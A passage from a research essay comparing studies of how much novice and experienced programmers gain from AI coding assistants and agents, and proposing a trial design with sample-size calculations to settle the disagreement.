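| Agents that work unsupervised (2025) | 0.3 | +105% | 0.3 | 20.2 | +7% | 1.4 |

Another comparison in the study is compatible with the opposite view. Human-authored commits rose by 199% among people who adopted Claude Code, but by only 43% among those who adopted GitHub's own agent for working alongside a developer. Demirer and colleagues suggest that Claude Code attracted more sophisticated programmers, who would have benefited more from any tool. The products may also have differed in quality, and the study can't separate the two causes.

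### Autocomplete or agent

The change from autocomplete to agents can't explain why the company trials and the *Science* study disagree. The trials ended in 2023 and the study's public code dates from 2024 or earlier, so both mostly predate the spread of agents. The public code would include functions that people copied from ChatGPT, but the trials did not test ChatGPT. Chat might help experienced programmers more because the user has to describe the problem and fit the answer into a project, but this is conjecture.

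The change to agents could matter more for later tools. Users have to specify and judge much larger pieces of work, which should make experience more valuable. Sarkar's acceptance rates fit this account. But the least active developers in Demirer's study still had the larger percentage gains after agents arrived, so the evidence that agents reversed who accepts more code does not yet extend to whose output grows more.

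### Commits, pull requests, hours and percentages

Measuring commits instead of pull requests is unlikely to change which group gains more. In the Microsoft trial, the less experienced group gained more on both measures, whether the researchers divided people by length of service or by rank. But junior developers gained 33 points more than senior ones in pull requests and only 5 points more in commits, so citing just one measure could make the gap look wide or almost absent.

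Measuring hours saved and measuring output could give opposite answers about who gains more. A student who uses an assistant to finish a fixed assignment in 6 hours instead of 10, then stops working, saves 40% of the time but makes no more commits. An employee who saves the same 4 hours will probably start the next task and make more commits. If novices on GitHub are more likely than veterans to resemble the student, counting commits would understate how much time novices save. This might help explain the *Science* result, though nobody has measured how novices on GitHub use the hours they save.

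Saying that "novices gain more" is misleading without specifying whether the gain is a percentage or an amount, because the choice reverses the ranking. In Demirer's figures for agents that work alongside the developer, the least active group gained 217%, or about 0.9 commits a week, while the most active gained 62%, or about 12.8 commits a week. The amounts are more useful to a manager who wants to know which licence will produce more code, and the percentages to a programmer who wants to know how much the tool will change their own work.

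### Length of service, years of coding and activity

The studies also define experience differently. Cui and colleagues used time at Microsoft and rank, Demirer and colleagues used recent activity, and the draft of the *Science* study used years on GitHub. Marta, who has programmed for 22 years, would count as new by length of service after moving to the payments company, and also by years on GitHub if she had never used it before.

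The choice between these definitions can reverse the answer even for the same people. In a hypothetical company of 300 developers, 100 are novices who joined recently and gain 20% from an assistant. Another 100 are veterans who also joined recently, and they gain 50% because they can direct the tool but don't yet know the code. The other 100 are long-serving veterans, who gain 10%. The less experienced group gains more if experience means length of service (an average of 35%, against 10%), but less if it means years of programming (20%, against an average of 30%).

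Microsoft's results give some reason to doubt that experienced recruits produced the large gains among its newer staff. Companies usually hire such recruits into higher ranks, so senior ranks should have gained a lot too. Their pull requests rose by only 7%, against 40% among junior ranks. However, the intervals around these figures are too wide to rule out the explanation.

Activity is an even less reliable measure of experience. A developer who makes one public commit every two weeks might be a student, or a principal engineer who works mainly in private code. Demirer's result for the least active group therefore measures how much occasional contributors gained, and many of them have probably programmed for decades.

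### Employees and open-source contributors

A junior developer at Microsoft has passed a demanding hiring process and has colleagues to review their code. A newcomer to GitHub may be in the first month of an online course. An assistant might help the developer greatly and the newcomer hardly at all, because using its code requires some skill. If so, gains would rise with ability at first, then fall as people needed less help. The company trials would mostly show the fall, while the public data might include more of the rise.

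Microsoft's figures hint that developers in the middle of the range gain most. When Cui and colleagues divided developers into four groups by previous output, the estimated gains in pull requests were 15%, 53%, 31% and 18%, from the lowest group to the highest. These estimates are too imprecise to establish the pattern. Demirer's results also count against it, since the least active contributors to public code had the largest percentage gain.

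That last result shows that the open-source setting can't explain the disagreement by itself. Demirer and Daniotti both counted commits in public code on GitHub, but Demirer found the largest percentage gains among the least active developers, while Daniotti found no significant gain among early-career ones. The two studies defined experience differently and used different methods. Demirer and colleagues compared adopters of a tool with other developers, while the *Science* study related a person's output to the share of their code written by AI. Either difference is a more promising explanation than the contrast between employees and volunteers.

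### Practice with AI tools

Participants at a retreat run by the software consultancy Thoughtworks argued that juniors use AI tools better because they have no habits to unlearn. A veteran used to writing every line might ask an agent for one small function at a time, while a junior might hand over the whole task. If so, a study that doesn't account for practice with AI may attribute the effects of that practice to youth or programming experience.

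If novices have had more practice with AI, it can hide an advantage that veterans would have with equal practice. Suppose every 100 hours with an agent adds 5 percentage points to the gain, and that novices have had 300 hours and veterans 100. Practice alone then puts novices 10 points ahead. If a study finds that novices gain only 6 points more, veterans would gain 4 points more if both groups had equal practice. Unequal practice could reverse the result in real data too, because early-career developers are more likely to use AI every day. In a study at Microsoft, newer employees were also more likely to try Copilot (82% against 72% by the end of the study) and to keep using it.

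Limited evidence suggests that programmers gain more from coding assistants with practice. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, a systematic review of research on coding assistants, Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) found four studies that discussed experience with AI tools, and its effects were neutral or, more often, positive. Cui and colleagues compared Copilot's effect in the first three months of use with its effect later. In an ordinary comparison over time, the gain in pull requests rose from 2% to 11%. In the analysis based on random assignment, the gain was 32% in both periods, but the margins of error were too large to detect moderate learning.

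Gains from better models can also be mistaken for gains from practice. Demirer and colleagues followed people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release in 2025. These users' gains declined and levelled off while Anthropic's best models were Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, then rose sharply after the release of Opus 4.5 in November. People who adopted Copilot soon after its release in 2022, while its model stayed the same, showed no later rise. The researchers conclude that better models, rather than practice, drove most of the growth. However, everyone in each group had used the tool for about the same time, so these results do not compare practised users with unpractised ones. Practice might also help only once a model is good enough to take on larger tasks.

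People also use the tools differently as the models change. Demirer and colleagues cite research by Sarkar and Melas-Kyriazi in which Cursor users sent its agent 44% more messages a week after Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 came out. The increase was concentrated in more complex tasks. A programmer who had spent two years learning to work around an older model's weaknesses might by then have needed to unlearn those habits.

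The two studies that favour veterans do not support the retreat's claim as a general rule. Less experienced programmers in the *Science* study used AI for more of their code without a significant gain, and less experienced users of Cursor accepted less of the agent's work. Juniors could still learn the tools faster but lack other knowledge they need to benefit from them. The field trials fit the claim better, but newer employees could have gained more from Copilot simply because they knew less. In METR's early-2025 trial, Becker and colleagues saw no obvious benefit from a little prior practice with Cursor.

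### The 2026 systematic review

Wittig and colleagues reviewed 45 papers and reports, excluding student-only studies. They found 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes, while the median paper used about five. Even "time to complete a task" was measured in ways ranging from clocked seconds to interview answers. The researchers therefore compared the direction of the results instead of calculating an average gain.

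Six of the reviewed studies discussed how programmers' experience relates to productivity. The review reports a trend towards larger benefits for juniors and mixed results for seniors. Some studies, including a 2024 field experiment published by the Bank for International Settlements, found smaller gains for seniors. Another found that only experienced developers benefited, and another that experienced developers became less productive.

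This trend is weaker than it sounds. The five studies the review cites for it include METR's early-2025 trial, which had no novices, and omit the trials by Cui and colleagues, which the review uses elsewhere. With so few studies, adding or removing one can noticeably change the result, and counting studies gives a small survey the same weight as a large experiment. The review also found that gains tended to shrink as tasks became more complex, which could produce a trend towards larger gains for juniors if they receive simpler work.

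Results were more favourable when researchers asked people about their gains than when they measured the gains. Of 90 results based on perceptions, 71% were positive and 7% negative, compared with 55% and 14% of 77 objective results. The difference is statistically significant, but Wittig and colleagues call the test exploratory because some papers contributed several results.

The wording of surveys may account for part of the difference. Someone who disagrees that an AI tool has improved their productivity may have noticed no change or become slower, and many questionnaires don't distinguish the two. The kind of evidence could also distort comparisons between experience levels. If researchers mostly surveyed juniors but measured the work of seniors, a count of positive results would favour juniors even if both groups gained the same amount.

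## What evidence would settle the disagreement

Field studies conflict partly because the novice and experienced programmers in them also differ in their familiarity with the code, their tasks and their review duties. To find out which difference matters, researchers have to vary one and hold the others constant, in a situation where the competing explanations predict different results.

### Rival predictions

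The pattern to explain is that experienced programmers save less time with an assistant than novices do, or rate it lower. In the table, "saving" means measured time saved, "opinion" means the programmer's own rating, and "gap" means the difference between experienced programmers and novices.

| Explanation | A veteran moves to an unfamiliar codebase | Both groups do the same fixed tasks in new code | The assistant gets documentation | Raters don't know whether a person or a model wrote the code | The programmer also reviews others' generated code |
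|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task difficulty and familiarity | Saving rises | Gap closes | Saving rises if the notes record unwritten knowledge | No change | No change |
| Data scarcity | No change if language and libraries stay the same | Gap closes | Saving rises on rare code | No change | No change |
| Identity threat | No change | Gap in opinion remains | No change | Veterans rate model-written code higher than before | Opinion may fall, as writing time shrinks |
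| Fault detection | Opinion may rise, as faults become harder to spot | Gap in opinion remains | Gap in opinion narrows, as faults become rarer | Veterans still mark faulty code down | No change |
| Review burden | No change if review duties stay the same | Gap closes | Little change | No change | Saving falls for anyone who reviews |
| Practice with the tools | No change | Gap remains until practice is equal | No change | No change | No change |

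Moving a veteran to an unfamiliar codebase mainly tests the familiarity explanation. If the assistant saves Marta much more time after she joins the payments company, that favours familiarity over data scarcity, threat, review burden and practice. Those four all predict no change, so the move can't distinguish between them. Under the fault detection explanation, Marta may also think better of the assistant, because she will miss more faults in code she doesn't know, but her measured time would not improve. An ordinary job move is a poor test because it usually also changes the language, duties and tools.

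Researchers could give experienced and novice programmers the same tasks in code that is new to all of them. Their disagreement should disappear if it came from familiarity, scarce data or reviewing, and remain if it came from threat, fault detection or practice. This test can't distinguish between the explanations within each set of three.

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) reports a small trial of this kind. 54 computer science students took a quiz on web programming and then had up to 50 minutes to build a variant of noughts and crosses. They were randomly assigned either an agent that edited the code or a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. Students with better quiz scores built better programs with the chatbot. With the agent, nearly everyone scored highly whatever their prior skill, although the more skilled students still understood their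 code better afterwards. The size of the gap on a fixed task may therefore depend on the tool, and also on how hard the task is, because a task that almost everyone completes can't show who gained more. The participants were all students, so the trial compares weaker and stronger beginners.

The data scarcity and familiarity explanations both predict that documentation should help, either because the model has seen little public code or because it lacks a veteran's unwritten knowledge. To tell them apart, researchers would need to vary what the documentation contains. The manual for a rare library would make up for scarce public code, while a page of Marta's notes, including the reason for the two-second pause, would supply the unwritten knowledge. The threat and practice explanations predict that neither document will make a difference, and the review burden explanation predicts very little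 difference.

Blind rating, in which programmers judge code without knowing whether a model wrote it, can show whether experienced programmers mark down a model's code because they feel threatened or because they see real faults. The fixed tasks cannot distinguish these two explanations. Hiding the code's origin should raise the ratings if the programmers feel threatened, but not if they see real faults. Researchers would need to know in advance which changes contain faults, or they could mistake harsh marking for skill. The other four explanations also predict no change in ratings, so blind rating cannot distinguish between them.

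Professional developers can do such ratings. For *ParanoiaEval* (2026), developers with at least five years' experience judged finished agent runs in random order without knowing which model had produced each one. They knew that an agent had done the work, which is harder to hide. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) compared 669 developers in projects that adopted agents with 228 in projects that didn't, and found that adoption was associated with 77% longer pull request descriptions. Raters could guess whether an agent had made a change from the length of its description alone, so researchers would have to remove the descriptions.

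If review burden causes the disagreement, asking programmers to review others' generated code should reduce the net time the assistant saves both novices and veterans. Programmers who feel threatened might also become less happy with the assistant, because reviewing leaves them less time to write code. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by recording hours rather than only opinions. The explanations based on familiarity, scarcity, fault detection and practice all predict no change.

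Practice is the hardest explanation to isolate with these five tests, because it mostly predicts that they will show no effect. A more direct test is to train both groups until they use the assistant equally well. Training is needed because access to a tool does not guarantee practice with it. In a 2025 laboratory trial with biology novices, described by METR (2026), 40% of participants never uploaded an image to the AI, although images might have helped them troubleshoot.

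### Trials that include both groups

No trial published by early December 2026 appears to have varied both experience and familiarity. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, November 2026) came fairly close, with 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short Java program with a chat assistant and another without. The researchers then planted four faults in each program and asked the participant to find them.

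Participants spent an average of 14.5 minutes writing with the assistant and 24.7 minutes without it. They later found 80% of the faults in the programs they had produced with the assistant, compared with 88.5% in those they had written alone, and spent 30 seconds longer searching the assisted programs. On tasks this small, the assistant saved far more time than participants lost through weaker understanding, but the result could be different for a program that somebody has to change a year later.

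Each additional year of professional programming was associated with about 5% more time per fault found, while each extra point on a five-point self-rating of programming skill was associated with 37% less. Because years and skill usually rise together, 35 people are too few to separate their effects reliably. The result is still a reason to test skill directly instead of inferring it from years. The analysis of fault-finding also assumes that experience matters equally with and without the assistant, so it doesn't show whether the assistant affected experienced and novice programmers differently.

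In an experiment cited in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience*, Zare and Assal compared the security of code that novice and experienced developers wrote with and without Copilot. Copilot generally made no difference for either group.

### A workable experiment

A better trial would recruit novices with less than three years of professional programming and veterans with more than ten. Everyone should have worked on their current codebase for one to two years, so that the groups know their own code about equally well. They should come from companies that maintain code in both a common language and a rare one, and should be able to work in both.

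Each person does 16 tasks of about 90 minutes. Eight are in their own codebase and eight in one they have never seen, and half of each set is in the rare language. That gives four kinds of task, with four of each. Participants use an assistant for two tasks of each kind, chosen at random.

*Beyond the Prompt* (2026) offers a model for testing developers on unfamiliar code. In March 2026, ten experienced developers used Copilot on a web application of about 67,000 lines that they had never seen. They worked on remote desktops for up to two and a quarter hours. They could run the tests at any time but could not read them, which makes it harder to write code that merely passes the tests.

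At least a week before the first task, participants answer the questionnaires on identity threat, report how long they have used AI tools, and take a short programming test without AI. They do this beforehand because a frustrating day with an agent could change how threatened they feel. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) also recommends measuring attitudes, AI experience and skill before random assignment.

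For each task, the participant reads the description and forecasts how long it will take without AI. The researchers reveal whether the assistant is allowed only after the participant has made this forecast. Oertel and colleagues also withheld this information at first, so that it could not affect how carefully people read the task. The researchers measure working time from screen recordings. After each task, the participant estimates how long it would have taken under the other condition.

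Researchers count the faults straight away, using hidden tests and reviewers who don't know how the code was produced. Six months later, they check how many changes somebody had to fix or undo. On another day, participants do some assisted tasks with documentation, rate code of unknown origin and review other participants' generated changes.

The researchers can then fit an extended version of the equation from METR's first trial:

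log *T* = *a* + *d* · log *F* + *m* + *AI* · (*b*₀ + *b*₁*V* + *b*₂*K* + *b*₃*R* + *b*₄*H* + *b*₅*P*) + error

*T* (time), *F* (forecast) and *AI* mean the same as in that equation, but *a* is now each person's usual speed. *V* marks veterans, *K* marks familiar code and *R* marks rare languages. *H* is the threat score, and *P* is practice with AI tools. The term *m* covers the effects of familiar code and rare languages on work without the assistant. Each *b* inside the brackets measures how much one factor changes the assistant's effect.

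If familiarity explains the disagreement, *b*₁ should be close to zero and *b*₂ should be large. Suppose the assistant saves 20 percentage points less in familiar code. Suppose also that veterans spend 80% of their ordinary work in such code and novices spend 40%. Familiarity then produces a gap of 0.4 × 20 = 8 points between the two groups in ordinary work. The trial would show no gap, because it gives both groups the same mixture of tasks.

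Feeling threatened should mainly affect participants' own estimates of how much time they saved. If veterans with high threat scores underestimate the savings shown in their recordings and other veterans don't, the bias is real. If both groups overestimate their savings, as the developers in METR's first trial did, threat is a poor explanation of veterans' complaints.

Researchers can randomly assign who uses an assistant, but not how experienced a programmer is. Even if experienced and novice programmers were matched on familiarity, rarity, threat and practice, any remaining gap could still come from another difference between them, such as education or the kind of employer.

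### The number of participants

Such measurements are noisy. In METR's late-2025 trial, the 95% interval for the 47 new developers ran from −15% to +9%. The calculation below gives the number of people a trial needs for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between novices' and veterans' savings.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error for 47 developers | (9 + 15) / (2 × 1.96) | 6.1 points |
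| Standard error of the difference between two such groups | 6.1 × √2 | 8.7 points |
| Standard error the trial needs | 10 / (1.96 + 0.84) | 3.6 points |
| Increase in the amount of data | (8.7 / 3.6)² | about 5.9 times |
| Developers in each group | 47 × 5.9 | about 275 |

The standard error measures how far an estimate typically falls from the true value by chance. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, so dividing its width by 3.92 gives the standard error. The difference between two groups has a standard error √2 times that of either group's estimate. For the third step, an 80% chance of detecting the true difference requires it to be 0.84 standard errors above the usual 5% significance threshold of 1.96. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of people, so the fourth step squares the ratio.

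The total is therefore about 550 people. By the same method, detecting a 10-point effect of the assistant in one combined group takes 138 people. This agrees with a rule of thumb in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* that testing whether an effect differs between groups takes about four times as many people as testing the effect itself.

The number of participants a study needs depends strongly on the size of the difference researchers want to detect. Detecting a 20-point difference would take about 70 people in each group, a 10-point difference about 275, and a 5-point difference about 1,100. The guidelines also recommend a stricter significance threshold of 0.5% for new claims about AI's effects, which would raise the number for a 10-point difference to about 470 in each group.

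The calculation assumes that novices' times vary as much as those of METR's developers, that each participant does about as many tasks as those developers did, and that nobody drops out. If a fifth of the participants dropped out, the trial would have to recruit about 345 people in each group. The calculation also treats percentages as if they added up exactly, which is close enough for effects of this size.

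A trial could need fewer developers if each one did more tasks. The late-2025 trial averaged about 14 tasks per developer. If the assistant's true effect varied between developers with a standard deviation of 10 points, most of the noise would come from individual tasks, and assigning 28 tasks each would reduce the number needed to about 145 developers per group. In TFD's reanalysis, the largest individual saving was 18 points above the average, so a standard deviation of about 10 points is plausible, though far from certain.

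With 550 people, the trial could also test the effects of familiarity and language rarity with about the same precision, because everyone works under both conditions. It would be less precise in measuring whether familiarity matters more for veterans than for novices. Comparing two differences doubles the standard error, so the trial could reliably detect only a difference of about 20 points or more.

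Few trials of AI assistance are as large as the proposed one. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, discussed 16 studies with the people who ran them. The studies had from under 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. The proposed trial would take 550 × 16 × 1.5 = 13,200 hours of tasks, which would cost $660,000 at the $50 an hour METR paid in late 2025, or almost $2 million at its earlier rate of $150. The biology trial that METR described had 153 participants and cost $1.9 million. Its main difficulty was finding staff to run it, which took four people more than a year.

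### People who refuse to work without AI

Paying developers may not be enough to get them to work without AI for a study. One developer told METR that going back to working without it felt like walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Losing such people matters even more when a study compares novices with veterans, because the two groups may refuse at different rates.

Suppose the novices and veterans who take part in a trial both save 15% of their time, and everyone who refuses would have saved 40%. If 30% of novices refuse, the true average for novices is 0.7 × 15 + 0.3 × 40 = 22.5%. If 10% of veterans refuse, their true average is 17.5%. The trial would find no gap even though novices save 5 percentage points more on average. Researchers should record the experience and expected savings of everyone who declines, so that they can at least calculate how large this distortion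 could be.

One of METR's proposed alternatives is a shorter, more intensive trial, possibly with higher pay. Giving up an agent for three days is easier than giving it up for three months, and researchers can supervise participants more closely. The median respondent in METR's survey of technical workers claimed to be willing to give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, which suggests that the pay would have to be generous, though METR considers the figure weak evidence. A short trial would also have to exclude long projects, where an agent might save weeks or cause damage that takes weeks to appear.

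Researchers could also give the comparison group a weaker tool instead of none. Balepur and colleagues used a restricted chatbot partly because people in no-AI groups often use ChatGPT anyway. Comparing an agent with a chatbot could show whether agents widen or narrow the gap between novices and experienced programmers, but it wouldn't show how much either tool helps compared with working alone.

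### Fixed tasks and whole-person assignment

METR's second alternative is to give everyone the same tasks, so that developers can't withhold the jobs they most want to do with AI and differences in difficulty don't distort the comparison. But the same task can't be in every developer's own codebase, so fixed tasks alone would leave out the familiar work in which veterans are supposed to gain least. The experiment above needs both fixed tasks and tasks in familiar code, with researchers or team leads choosing the familiar ones so that participants can't select them.

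A trial could instead assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. This removes the temptation to withhold particular tasks and lets people organise their work around an agent. However, METR expects more people to refuse to take part, since half would lose AI altogether. The trial would also be less precise, because it could not compare each programmer's work with and without AI.

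A company can avoid some of these problems when it introduces a new agent by randomly choosing which teams get it first. The teams still waiting form the comparison group, and nobody has to give up a tool they already use. Paskov and colleagues list such phased introductions among the solutions that researchers suggested. The teams should include both novices and veterans, and the company should record everyone's review time, because the agent may save time for one team but take up another's.

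### Transcripts and other records

METR also proposes using existing records, which costs less than running a trial and doesn't require anyone to work without AI. In its analysis of Claude Code sessions, METR counted a person as working during any ten-minute period in which they typed a message, and used a language model to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. When checked against 34 human estimates, the model's estimates were within a factor of two or three on average.

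This method can't compare novices with veterans without a major change, because it measures both against the same imaginary experienced engineer. Suppose the model estimates that a task would take that engineer four hours, and Tom and Marta each finish it in one hour with an agent. Both appear to have worked four times as fast. But if Tom would have needed ten hours alone and Marta two, he worked ten times as fast and she worked twice as fast.

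Records of output have a similar weakness. One METR researcher inferred from an eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, but this assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Epoch AI warns that its own estimates from engineers' output are upper limits on the time saved, because AI also changes what engineers build.

A comparison group also helps show whether agents caused a change. Awan found that reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive after developers adopted agents, but the same happened in projects without agents, so the agents were probably not the cause. Within a trial, transcripts can still show what people asked for and how much practice they had. METR's remaining proposals are better questionnaires and tests of agents working alone. Those tests involve no programmer, so they can't measure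 the effect of experience.

### Parallel agents and changing tools

Task time is hard to define when a programmer runs several agents. Suppose Marta starts an agent on task A, works on task B for 40 minutes, and then spends 10 minutes checking A. Task A took 50 minutes by the clock but little more than 10 minutes of her attention. If B had been randomly assigned to the no-AI condition, she would have had an agent running on A during supposedly unassisted work.

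Researchers could assign whole days, rather than single tasks, to work with or without AI, and count how much of a fixed list of tasks each person finishes to an acceptable standard. Participants could then run as many agents as they liked on AI days. METR likewise recommends that future trials allow several tasks at once or use larger tasks that suit parallel agents. Assigning whole days loses some precision, because one bad day affects a whole set of tasks, but it would show whether experienced programmers are better at managing several agents, which a trial of one task at a time would miss.

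The tools may also change before the results appear. Four new frontier models came out during the biology trial. A developer in METR's early-2025 trial wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that the models had since become much more capable. The developer wasn't sure of having used agents at the start.

Researchers can use the same model version throughout a trial, or at least enrol novices and veterans at the same rate so that both groups encounter each new version equally. To keep the findings current, the METR post proposes large trials about twice a year, or a continuous trial that adds participants as new models appear. It also recommends recording predictions in advance. Estimates of the saving will go out of date quickly, but repeated trials could show whether the gap in savings between familiar and unfamiliar code is shrinking as agents improve.

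### Disagreements about what is worth wanting

Measurements can show how long Tom's refund report takes with an agent, how many faults remain in it and how much time its reviewers lose. They can also show whether Tom and Marta correctly estimate how much time they save. Measurements can't determine how much an hour saved is worth compared with understanding the code better or enjoying writing it.

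Students in Balepur and colleagues' study preferred the agent because it was quick and easy to use, although they reported understanding their code less well. A teacher could accept all the measurements and still want the students to use the chatbot. The same person may also want different things at different times. In interviews with Oertel and colleagues, seven participants said they avoided generating code for hobby projects or when learning something new, while eleven were comfortable handing over simple, unimportant or easily checked tasks.

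The trial could also estimate how much of the disagreement comes from mistaken beliefs about the facts and how much from differences in what programmers want from their work. At the end, researchers would show participants the measured time savings, faults and review time for people like them, then ask again how useful they find the assistant. If novices' and veterans' answers move closer together, mistaken beliefs caused some of the original disagreement. Any remaining difference would reflect what they want from their work, unless some participants don't believe the results. Researchers should therefore ask whether they do.

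Researchers could also ask what people would give up to keep the assistant. METR suggests taking AI away from some respondents for a month, so that their answers have consequences. Researchers could then compare how much novices and experienced programmers value the assistant on the same scale.
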